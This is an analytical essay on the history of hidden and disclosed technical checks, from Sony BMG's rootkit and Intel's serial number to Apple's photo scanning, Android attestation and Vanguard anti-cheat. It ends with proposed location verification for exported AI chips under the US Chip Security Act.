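| Sony BMG's CDs, 2005 | Use of protected discs; the player also reported the album | Inadequately; the rootkit and the reporting not at all | Security holes, disabled CD drives | Mark Russinovich, by chance | Recall, settlements, FTC order |
| Windows Genuine Advantage, daily contact, 2006 | Whether new settings were available | No | Undisclosed contact; no known damage | Lauren Weinstein, following online rumours | Microsoft removed it |
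| Windows Genuine Advantage, validation, 2007 | Whether Windows was licensed | Yes | Fewer than 12,000 computers wrongly flagged; some lost features | Customers | Microsoft fixed the servers and kept the check |
| TurboTax activation, tax year 2002 | Whether the copy was tied to this computer | Yes, but many learned of it only on installing | No printing or filing from a second computer | Customers | Intuit withdrew it and apologised |
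| Windows activation, since 2001 | Whether the copy was licensed | Yes | Under 30 minutes of wrongful refusals in August 2007 | Not applicable: users see the request | Microsoft kept it |

### Why scandals are a skewed sample

Case histories are good evidence of how a check fails, because they follow events that no laboratory test would include. For example, the repairs went wrong in two of these cases, with Sony BMG's uninstallers opening new security holes and Microsoft's 2007 correction fixing only one of two services. A company that tested its check but not how to withdraw it would have missed both problems.

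The histories also suggest that customers notice an open check much sooner than a hidden one. TurboTax users complained within weeks of the start of tax season, because the program stopped them from printing. XCP's rootkit went unreported for half a year, until Russinovich found it by chance.

But these cases are on record because something went wrong and somebody noticed, so they cannot show how often checks fail. Suppose that 200 programs contain a check and that 20 of the checks harm users. Outsiders discover ten of the harmful checks and miss the other ten. The press reports on the ten that were discovered and on two harmless ones. Someone who studies those reports may conclude that 83% of checks (ten of 12) do harm, when the true figure is 10%.

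MediaMax 3.0, an older version of SunnComm's program, shows that software of this kind can be in use for years without causing a scandal. A company that later became part of Sony BMG began selling discs with it in 2003, and about 10.3 million went into distribution. The program also put some software on the computer before showing the licence, and it came without an uninstaller. Halderman published a technical analysis of it in 2003, but Sony BMG did not stop making the discs until November 2005, after Russinovich's discovery drew attention to a different program. Nobody reported a security hole in MediaMax 3.0, which may be why it attracted so little notice, but people who bought the discs had no more say over the installation than buyers of the later version.

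To estimate how common such checks are, researchers would need to choose programs without knowing whether anyone had complained about them, then examine every one. This method would still miss failures on a company's own servers, such as Microsoft's in 2007.

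## Device identifiers, attestation and scanning: case histories

The copy protection on Sony BMG's CDs and the copy protection in TurboTax each covered only one company's products. Between 1999 and 2023, Intel, Microsoft, Apple and Google each proposed a check that would have covered whole classes of computers, phones or websites, whatever people used them for. All four companies withdrew their proposals or scaled them back. Two other kinds of check, on Android phones and in online games, also drew complaints but are still in use in 2026.

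### Intel's processor serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III processor would contain a unique number that programs could read. An online shop could ask for the number as well as a password, to confirm that a customer was using their usual computer. Employers could use it to keep track of their PCs, and software companies could tie a program to one machine to prevent copying.

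Three privacy groups announced a boycott on 25 January, objecting that companies could use the number to follow a person around the internet. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) quotes Jason Catlett of Junkbusters, one of the groups, calling the feature "toxic to privacy". Intel promised the same day that the number would stay off until the user turned it on. It had originally planned to supply a program for switching the number off, but the number would have come back on at every restart.

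That promise was weaker than it sounded. Gladman's *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (1999) describes two switches, one in Intel's program and one in the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC. Intel recommended "off" for its own program but "on" for the BIOS. A computer set up this way would start with the number readable, and any installed program could arrange to read it before Windows ran Intel's program. PC makers also made the final decision on factory settings. Catlett called Intel's promise "sleight of hand" for that reason, according to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), though Intel replied that its program would be available for every computer with the chip.

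The number was also poor evidence of which machine a customer was using, because a website could get it only from software that the customer could alter. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared it to an identity card that shopkeepers aren't allowed to look at, so they have to accept whatever number the customer tells them. He expected criminals to alter the software while everyone else lost some privacy.

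Gladman, writing for a British civil liberties group, thought the main issue was who had the right to weigh the risks and benefits, and that the argument over them missed this. He objected to Intel making the decision for millions of PC owners without consulting them, not to a serial number in principle.

Few people complained to Intel directly. In March 1999 the company told PC makers that it was getting a hundred or more queries a day about privacy, compared with thousands a day about a fault in its Pentium chip in 1994, when a tenth as many people were online. These figures come from a confidential Intel briefing, which The Register published as *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (2000), and Intel had an interest in making the protest look small.

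Intel nevertheless left the serial number out of its next processor, Willamette, in 2000. An anonymous source at the company told the reporter Declan McCullagh that the gains were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000) also reports that Intel dropped hardware support for digital certificates, which banks would have liked. Officially, Intel denied that privacy groups had influenced it. An Intel spokesman told The Register (*So farewell then, Intel PSN*, 2000) that security companies had not taken up the number, and Microsoft said it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

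Both explanations can be true. Intel had little reason to put up with bad publicity for a feature that nobody used. If banks and software companies had built their products around the number, the same protest might have failed.

### Palladium

Intel said that better technology was coming from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which later became the Trusted Computing Group. In *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) describes the serial number as the first step in a larger Intel programme. He suspects that public reaction led Intel to seek "safety in numbers" by joining with Microsoft and others.

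Microsoft announced its version, Palladium, in 2002 and later renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003) describes its four parts. The first would use hardware to keep programs out of each other's memory. The second would use hardware to protect what passed between the keyboard, the program and the screen. The third, sealed storage, would encrypt a file so that only the program that created it could open it, and only on the same computer. For example, if a virus emailed someone's diary to a stranger, the stranger couldn't read it. The fourth was remote attestation.

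Schoen thought that all four could improve security, but he mainly criticized attestation. He recalled that Microsoft's MSN website had briefly turned away people who used other companies' browsers. They got in by changing their browsers to identify as Microsoft's, which attestation would have made impossible. To illustrate his warning about the cost of switching to a rival, Anderson described a law firm that wanted to replace Microsoft Office. The firm might hold protected documents from a thousand clients and need permission from each of them to convert the files.

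Schoen was not reassured that owners could decline to provide attestation, because he expected services to put them under enormous pressure to agree.

In May 2004 Microsoft product manager Mario Juarez said the company was shelving its NGSCB project because customers and software makers did not want to rewrite their programs for it, according to CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage*. Days later Microsoft called such a report completely inaccurate. *Microsoft Modifying Palladium* (Fisher, 2004) reported the company's new account, that it was reworking the technology to make it easier to use.

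The resulting product was much smaller. Schoen (2005) reported from a Microsoft conference that the next version of Windows, later named Vista, would not support remote attestation. It would use the TPM to protect the key to an encrypted hard disk, so that a thief who moved the disk to another computer could not read it. Authorised users could still copy or move their files.

Microsoft, like Intel, gave a commercial reason, and nobody can say how far the criticism had discouraged its customers. But Microsoft's choice of what to keep and what to drop closely matched the critics' objection. It kept disk encryption, which protects the owner and sends no evidence to anyone else. Schoen still saw a possible "smooth upgrade path" from disk encryption to software that restricts the owner.

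### Apple's photo scanning

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would search for known images of child sexual abuse. Other companies searched photos after customers had uploaded them. Apple wanted the phone to do part of the work, as follows:

1. Apple would put a list of hashes of known abuse images on every phone, encrypted so that the owner could not read it.
2. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage, the phone would calculate the photo's hash. Unlike SHA-256, this kind of hash is meant to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture.
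3. The phone would attach the encrypted result of the comparison to the upload. Apple could read the results only if an account had enough matches.
4. Apple's staff would then look at the matching pictures and report confirmed abuse.

Apple published unusually detailed technical documents and set out several safeguards. It planned to start with a threshold of about 30 matches before flagging an account, and it put the chance of wrongly flagging one at less than one in a trillion per year. Each hash had to come from at least two child protection organisations under different governments. Apple promised to refuse government requests to search for anything else.

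Suppose the phone wrongly matches one innocent photo in a million, and a customer has 100,000 innocent photos. The customer can expect 0.1 false matches and has about a 10% chance of at least one. If each error is independent, the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 is roughly 0.1³⁰/30!, which is less than one in 10⁶⁰. But thirty nearly identical holiday pictures could all match by mistake, which is one reason to have a person check them.

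Critics objected more to the potential for surveillance and censorship than to the system's accuracy. The EFF called Apple's plan a "backdoor to increased surveillance and censorship around the world". In October 2021 Hal Abelson and 13 other security specialists, including Anderson and Schneier, made the fullest case against it in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that scanning on the phone can fail, that criminals can evade it, and that governments can abuse it. Police could gain access to material on a private device without a warrant or any suspicion of its owner. The software compares hashes and cannot tell what a picture shows, so a different list would make it search for political posters instead. Apple promised to refuse such a list, but a government could press it to change that policy.

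Putting the software on the phone also exposed it to attack. In the same month as the announcement, programmers extracted an early version of the hash function from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple said the extracted version was not final and that other safeguards would catch such tricks.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In a statement quoted in MakeUseOf's *Why Apple Abandoned Plan to Scan iCloud Photos*, Apple said that children can be protected "without companies combing through personal data". According to Cult of Mac, some Apple employees had quietly joined the opposition. Apple kept a separate feature that warns children before they send or receive nude pictures. AppleInsider's *Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse material is dead* notes that it does not tell their parents.

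In 2023 a child safety group challenged Apple's decision to drop its plan to scan for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In response, Apple gave reasons that largely agreed with the plan's critics. IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) quotes Apple's head of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, as saying that scanning could create openings for data thieves, lead to "bulk surveillance", and encourage demands to search encrypted messages too. Apple dropped the plan even though the system might have found abuse that now goes undetected, and few purposes have a stronger moral claim than protecting children.

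### Web Environment Integrity

Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity in 2023. A website would ask a visitor's browser for evidence about the device. The browser would get a signed answer from a verifier, such as Google's service on an Android phone, and pass it to the website, much as in the passport model. The website would then decide how to treat the visitor.

Google's list of uses, reproduced by 9to5Google, included detecting fake social media activity, automated ad clicks, bulk account creation, and cheating in web games. Critics objected that the proposal would bring DRM to the open web. The proposal closely resembled the first abuse Schoen had warned about 20 years earlier, in which a website turns away visitors who cannot prove they use approved software. The maker of a new browser would have needed approval from its competitors.

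The engineers had foreseen this danger and considered withholding the answer for a small share of visitors. Websites would then lose legitimate visitors if they turned away everyone without an answer. This would have protected people with unusual browsers, but only by weakening the check, because a bot with no valid answer could pass for a visitor whose answer the verifier had withheld.

In November 2023 Google announced in its Android Developers Blog (2023) that the Chrome team was no longer considering the Web Environment Integrity proposal. Google planned instead to test a narrower check for web content shown inside Android apps. According to OSnews' *Google drops Web Environment Integrity proposal*, Google said it had no plans to extend the check beyond embedded media such as streaming video and audio.

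### Android's Play Integrity checks

Google kept a similar check it already had for apps. When an Android app uses Play Integrity, Google's servers report whether the phone is in an approved condition, whether the app is the version Google recognises, and whether the user got it from Google Play. Google is the verifier, and the app's developer is the relying party. A bank can use this report to keep its app off phones with tampered software.

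A phone can also fail an attestation check because its owner has installed another operating system. GrapheneOS is a version of Android designed for stronger security and privacy. Its developers say Play Integrity and similar checks from Apple shut out such systems and lock people into approved products, according to Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026). They make the same complaint about reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots on websites. If they are right, some visitors to the open web may face a problem like the one critics of Web Environment Integrity feared.

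GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* asks app makers to check phones using Android's standard hardware attestation, in which the phone produces signed evidence that identifies its operating system. App makers can then accept GrapheneOS's keys as well as those of ordinary Android phones. GrapheneOS argues that this evidence is stronger and does not depend on Google's servers. In posts copied under the title *It might actually be over*, GrapheneOS says it is making "decent progress" in persuading app makers, but that only regulation would solve the problem everywhere.

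This remedy would move the decision from Google to thousands of app makers. A lesser-known operating system might have to persuade each of them separately. A common list of approved systems would save that work, but somebody would have to control it. In March 2026 GrapheneOS rejected one such European scheme, Unified Attestation, because phone makers would manage the list. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) adds that many people with alternative systems cannot use their banking apps.

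Google's figures suggest that changes to the checks affect few phones at a time. Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* says the company expected a stricter hardware requirement to affect about 0.4% of verdicts on newer phones, and the number of verdicts confirming a Google Play licence to fall by about 2.5%. These estimates exclude phones that were already failing. Even 0.4% of a billion phones would be 4 million, and their owners may have no good substitute for a banking app.

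Google also has a commercial interest in these protections. The Android Developers Blog (2025) describes an option to check where an app came from. If someone got a protected app outside Google Play, the check prompts them to get it there instead. This can protect people from tampered copies, but it also brings customers to Google's store.

### Anti-cheat software

Riot Games released its Vanguard anti-cheat software with the shooting game Valorant in 2020. Part of it runs in the kernel, where it can detect cheats that ordinary programs cannot. secret.club's *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* (2020) points out that rival products also ran in the kernel but drew less anger. Vanguard differed by starting when the computer booted and staying loaded when nobody was playing. Starting early makes technical sense because a cheat that gets into the kernel first can hide from software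 that starts later, as XCP hid its files.

In 2021 Riot began requiring a TPM and Secure Boot for Valorant on Windows 11 (Kicevski, 2021, *Valorant's Vanguard Enforcing Both TPM and Secure Boot on Windows 11*). Secure Boot allows a computer to start only software with an approved signature. In 2024 Riot added Vanguard to League of Legends, then about 15 years old. Vanguard does not work on Linux, so people who had been playing the game there lost access to it.

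Some Windows users lost access too. One told Riot that they would have to go back to Windows 10 or buy a new computer, and Riot replied that the TPM rule stood, according to PC Gamer's *We have not confirmed any instance of Vanguard bricking anyone's hardware*. Riot justified the change by saying that 1 in 15 recent games had included a bot or a player using a script. It said it could not confirm claims that Vanguard had made computers unusable.

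Riot was also confident about its bans. TechSpot's *League of Legends receives controversial Vanguard anti-cheat* reports Riot's view that most players who appeal are lying, have paid someone who cheated on their behalf, or have malware that Vanguard detected. Players in the last group may not have cheated at all, which Riot may not have meant to concede.

Other publishers adopted similar requirements in 2025. Battlefield 6 requires Secure Boot, and Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 requires Secure Boot and a TPM.

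On 24 June 2026 Riot added an "On-Demand" mode that loads Vanguard, its anti-cheat software, only when someone starts one of Riot's games. The mode requires a recent version of Windows 11, a TPM, Secure Boot and several other protections. According to *Riot Games' Vanguard anti-cheat can now be enabled only while playing*, Windows keeps a secure record of every driver loaded since the computer started, and Vanguard uses it to find out what happened before the game began. (Drivers are programs that operate hardware, usually from inside the kernel.) In this mode, Vanguard therefore doesn't have to monitor drivers from startup.

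Attestation allowed less monitoring of these players. Riot's program spends less time in the kernel, but in return it gets a list of drivers, which may reveal what equipment someone owns. TweakTown's *Vanguard no longer has to run at startup* reports that about 35% of players qualify automatically. Others can change their settings or keep the always-on version. For that version, NerfPlz (2026) lists Secure Boot as mandatory on Windows 11 and optional on Windows 10.

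Riot's head of anti-cheat, Phillip Koskinas, said the company might add more checks but would keep them optional except at the most competitive levels, at the highest ranks and "on the strangest devices", as quoted in PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off when you're not playing*. Someone with an unusual computer may therefore face stricter checks without having done anything wrong.

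### Why some checks stayed

| Check | Could users refuse? | Who stood to gain most | Benefit users could see | Alternatives shut out? | How the purpose could widen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's serial number | Yes, though the off switch was weak | Employers, shops, software makers | Little | No | Tracking people across websites |
| Palladium's attestation | Yes, but services could then refuse them | Software and media companies | Little | Critics feared so | Lock-in and censorship |
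| Apple's photo scanning | Yes, by not using iCloud for photos | Abused children | None | No | Searching for other images |
| Web Environment Integrity | Unclear; websites could turn them away | Websites and advertisers | Little | Critics feared so | Blocking unapproved browsers |
| Play Integrity | Only by giving up the app | App makers and Google | Little | Yes | Steering users to Google Play |
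| Vanguard | Only by giving up the game | Players and Riot | Fewer cheats | Yes | More games and stricter checks |

Whether a check was compulsory doesn't explain whether people tolerated it in these cases. Apple's scan met a backlash even though iPhone owners could have avoided it by keeping photos out of iCloud, while Vanguard remains in use even though League of Legends players must run it or stop playing. Shutting out alternatives doesn't explain which checks companies abandoned either. Play Integrity and Vanguard do this now and remain in use, whereas critics only feared that Palladium and Web Environment Integrity, both abandoned, would do it.

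Vanguard has lasted partly because its benefit is visible to the players who have to run it. Cheats spoil the game for them, so many have their own reason to want the software. Play Integrity has no such appeal, because most people never notice it. It probably lasts because app makers want it and only a small minority of people own phones that fail its checks.

Demand from other businesses separates the two groups better than anything in the table. Software companies ignored Intel's processor serial number and did not want to rewrite their programs for Palladium. Banks already rely on Play Integrity, and game publishers pay for anti-cheat software because they lose players to cheats. Timing also mattered, because Apple and Google could easily drop plans that nobody yet depended on. Six well-known cases cannot prove this explanation, but it fits them better than the idea that companies give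 in to the loudest protest.

As with Windows activation, a check's survival doesn't show that it is fair. A GrapheneOS user whose bank rejects their secure phone has good reason to complain, even if such users are too few to worry the bank.

### Whether disclosure decides the outcome

After developers found the hidden marker in Claude Code, Thereallo and Schmalbach both argued that Anthropic should have disclosed it. That would have answered the complaint about secrecy, but these histories suggest it would not have guaranteed acceptance. Apple explained its plan in more detail than most companies do, and critics used those details against it. Google published its browser proposal for comment. Microsoft announced Palladium so early that Juarez later described it as "very, very far off in the future". Riot told players about Vanguard's driver, and that check survived. Since all these companies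 disclosed the basic design, disclosure cannot explain why only some of the checks lasted.

Disclosure affected when the argument took place and how much damage followed. Critics challenged Apple's plan before any phone had reported a photo, so Apple had no victims to compensate. Sony BMG's customers learned of the rootkit only after buying the discs, and the company faced a recall and lawsuits. A company that discloses a check may be more likely to have to drop it, but can usually do so with less damage to itself and its customers.

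Disclosing a finished design also falls short of consultation, because people can object to the design but have little chance to suggest a better one. Intel told the public about its serial number in advance, but Gladman complained that the company had already made the decision. Apple surprised many people in 2021 by announcing a finished design.

### How a check's purpose can widen

The most influential argument against Apple was about uses it had not proposed. Such arguments are easy to make and hard to disprove, since almost any technology might do harm later. They are more convincing when the change would take little work, when the people affected could not see it, and when somebody powerful would want it.

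Apple's plan met all three conditions. A new list of hashes would have changed what the phones searched for, owners could not read the list, and many governments would like to find banned images. In 2003, Anderson had predicted that censorship through trusted computing would advance step by step, beginning when a well-intentioned police force obtained an order against a pornographic picture of a child.

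Once Apple had built its planned scanning system, it could no longer tell a government that it had no means of searching iPhones for political images. Defenders of the plan could point out that Apple already controls the iPhone's software and could add such a search in any update. But without the scanning system, a government that demanded the search would be asking Apple to build a new system and explain it to the public.

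The checks that stayed in use suggest that purposes often widen, but that companies can also reduce a check when they have other evidence or enough reason to do so. Vanguard spread from one game to others and acquired stricter hardware requirements, and Google's protections against tampered apps can now also direct people to its store. However, Vanguard's On-Demand mode reduced the time it spends in the kernel, and Google replaced its browser proposal with something narrower.

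An update could have widened the marker in Claude Code just by adding the names of universities, newspapers or rival American companies to its two lists, and ordinary users would not have noticed. Publishing the lists would let outsiders detect such a change but not prevent it. Limiting what the software can send is a firmer safeguard. The disk encryption that survived from Palladium produces no report for anyone else, so Microsoft could not use it to check on customers without adding a way to send one.

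## Location checks on AI chips

Smugglers get around US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China by buying the chips legally in a third country and sending them on. Some members of Congress want chips in foreign AI data centres to report where they are, so that officials can tell when some go missing.

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia to import the chips, relabel them and ship them to China. The article cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, pointed out that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department had a reliable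 way to know who held a chip after export.

A location report is a kind of configuration report, like the hardware checks on how chips are connected that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed.

### How a delay becomes a distance

GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. Supporters of location checks prefer to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

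1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time that has passed.
4. It converts that time into the greatest distance the chip could be from the server.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance.

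How useful a location check is depends on where the server is. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, while Hanoi is about 800 km from Guangzhou and only 140 km from the Chinese border.

| Round trip | Greatest distance | If the server is in Singapore | If the server is in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is not in China | The chip is not in China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip is not in China | It could be in Guangzhou |
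| 30 ms | 3,000 km | It could be in Shenzhen | It could be in Beijing |

A chip would have to reply to a server in Hanoi within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it is not in China. Each reply time places the chip inside a circle around the server, so using several servers can narrow the area to where the circles overlap.

These figures apply only if the signal travels through ordinary fibre. A radio signal travels through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow for a distance of up to 1,500 km if the reply took 10 milliseconds. The chip also needs time to sign the number. If signing always took at least 2 milliseconds, the signal would have travelled for at most 8 milliseconds, and the fibre limit would fall to 800 km. But the verifier can subtract the signing time only if it is certain that the chip cannot sign faster.

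### What the reply proves

A fast reply shows that the chip's private key was within a certain distance of the server at that moment. A smuggler cannot fake a fast reply by placing an ordinary computer near the server, because that computer doesn't have the key. It would have to send the random number to the chip in China and wait for the signature, which would slow the reply. The smuggler could cheat by copying the key to a computer in Malaysia, but extracting it would require defeating the chip's hardware protection.

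A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that really is in Singapore may take 30 milliseconds to reply if the network is busy or the cable takes a long route. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be in China, broken, switched off, in storage or behind a firewall.

A smuggler who has moved a chip to Shenzhen has no reason to let it respond to a location check, so the check would probably detect most smuggling through chips that stop responding. Officials would then have to distinguish smuggled chips from those that stopped responding because of a fault, which might require a visit to the data centre.

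A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad. A chip in Malaysia would pass every location check even if a laboratory in Beijing were using it to train a model. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in November 2026 with a rule requiring licences for some of these rentals.

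### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The most recent detailed version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed it as an addition to the annual defence bill. Any version Congress adopts may differ.

Within a year of becoming law, the bill would require the Commerce Department to ensure that covered chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. The rule would cover chips for AI data centres, but not ordinary processors or chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. It would therefore not apply to someone with a gaming computer.

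Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The amendment lists four options:

- **Audits.** Inspectors periodically visit the approved site or count the chips there.
- **Certification.** A US-based company, its subsidiary, or another organisation that the department considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips. The amendment calls this an "attestation", but it means a company's statement, not signed evidence from a machine.
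- **Location pings.** The chip answers a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware (the built-in software that operates the chip).
- **Other methods.** The department may accept anything else that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random. A company that knew when inspectors were coming could move chips back for the visit. This is a good objection, but the department could fix the problem in its regulations.

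The amendment does not specify who would run the landmark servers or receive their measurements first. It leaves the rules for sharing information to later regulations, which could require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would first get a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault.

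The department could also keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current end-user, and require designers, sellers, distributors and others to supply the information. This record would reveal more than the pings, which can leave a
chip's location uncertain within a circle of 1,000 km radius, an area of more than 3 million square kilometres. A complete record would show how many chips each company has and where. The amendment sets no time limit for keeping entries and gives companies no procedure for correcting wrong ones.

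**Limits.** The amendment does not apply to chips in the United States. It also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable the chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop the chip from working outside a permitted area. This is weaker than a ban on such requirements, because the same passage leaves the department's other export control powers unchanged.

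The bill became more cautious as it moved through the House. The Senate bill as introduced, published by GovInfo, did not list audits or certification in its definition of a chip security mechanism. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July working copy that mixes old and new wording, includes both and extends the first deadline from 180 days to a year. Its subjects for future study include ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how illegally acquired chips function. The 2026 amendment mentions neither. Verifying workloads would have checked how chips are used, which is more intrusive than checking their location.

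### The bill's position in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The House passed its version of the NDAA on 22 July, but Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that this version lacked chip restrictions comparable to those in the Senate's proposal.

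In the Senate, the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports were due to go into a package of amendments to the defence bill in July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Jim Banks' office. But Democrats had just blocked debate on the whole bill for reasons unrelated to chips. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that they objected to the military action against Iran and the overall cost.

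By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put all three chip bills in the final NDAA. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to anonymous sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had given lawmakers comments on the three bills but had not endorsed them.

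### Feasibility, cost and trust

The chip industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposes "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms that are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He also warns that rushing such mandates into law could weaken global trust in American chips.

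Supporters reply that the main parts already exist. Modern graphics chips can sign evidence of their identity, and researchers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100. James Petrie, who co-wrote the proposal for security hardware beside AI chips, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the key the method needs. The demonstration is good evidence that the check is possible, but it doesn't show how often the check would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips on networks of varying quality.

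Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia privately agrees that tracking its chips is feasible. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalls its representatives saying, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing from Nvidia in writing. The company did not respond to requests for comment.

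IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. It also estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The H100 demonstration used rented cloud servers, so the real figure could be lower. For the government, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) allows for ten extra employees and $12 million through 2031. None of these figures includes sales that American companies might lose, which is the cost the industry fears most.

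Industry executives say mandatory tracking would discourage export deals of all kinds, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, and trade groups say Chinese competitors would gain. Transformer considers this possible but notes that Huawei's chips remain far behind American ones in quality and production volume. Foreign buyers may dislike the check and still buy American chips. The industry has an interest in predicting lost sales, but some supporters of tracking also stand to benefit. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reports that the bill is backed by a group of companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments, which could win business from it.

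Supporters have a strong privacy case for the pings themselves, because the timing method requires neither an exact address nor the data the chip is processing. It requires much less information than an inspector would see in a server room. Their privacy case is weaker for the government's record of locations and end-users.

Security is harder to judge in advance. Firmware that answers outside messages gives attackers something new to study, and a list of large chip clusters would interest spies and thieves. Huizenga's amendment requires the department to examine whether later, more advanced mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities, and to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and security. It does not explicitly extend these requirements to the first mechanisms, which would arrive sooner. For those, the department would have to consult experts and follow good security practice.

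### Nvidia's software and the Chinese reaction

Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about the security of its chips. Transformer suggests that the proposed tracking law had added to their concern. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued that both are bad ideas.

With the timing method, a landmark server can measure a chip's reply without being able to enter the chip or turn it off. But China had some reason for concern, because the July draft's wording about changing how smuggled chips function could have covered slowing or disabling them. A buyer who cannot read the firmware also has to trust Nvidia about what it does. As in the later dispute over Claude Code, "backdoor" was the wrong word, but the argument was also about trust in an American supplier.

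In December 2025 Nvidia introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can help locate its chips. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia presented it as a way to monitor the health, integrity and inventory of their hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software estimates where the chips are using network delays and data from the chips.

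According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program on the customer's servers is open source and can only read data, not change how the chips work. It sends this data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that the parts are genuine and their configuration is intact. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

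In less than a year, Nvidia's optional software for managing data centres became mandatory for some companies and a tool for government inspections. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required it of Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, it announced that it would require the software from all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. They would use it to show US export officials what equipment they have and where it is.

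Nvidia announced this three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee. At the time, US authorities were investigating one of its large customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not disclosed the penalties for refusing to use it. It has not given a start date either.

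This rollout weakens the industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible. It does not show that the software would catch a determined smuggler, because it covers only the chips of customers who agreed to run it.

### Whether a US law adds legitimacy abroad

A law has some advantages over Nvidia's own rule. Anyone can read the law, and Huizenga's amendment would require public consultation and regular reports to Congress. Nvidia can change its conditions whenever it likes. Americans also have a reason to accept a check they might dislike if their elected representatives approved it.

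That reason doesn't apply to a cloud company in Malaysia, whose owners, staff and customers have no vote in US elections. The amendment also exempts chips inside the United States, so most of the voters who could punish Congress for a bad check would never be subject to it.

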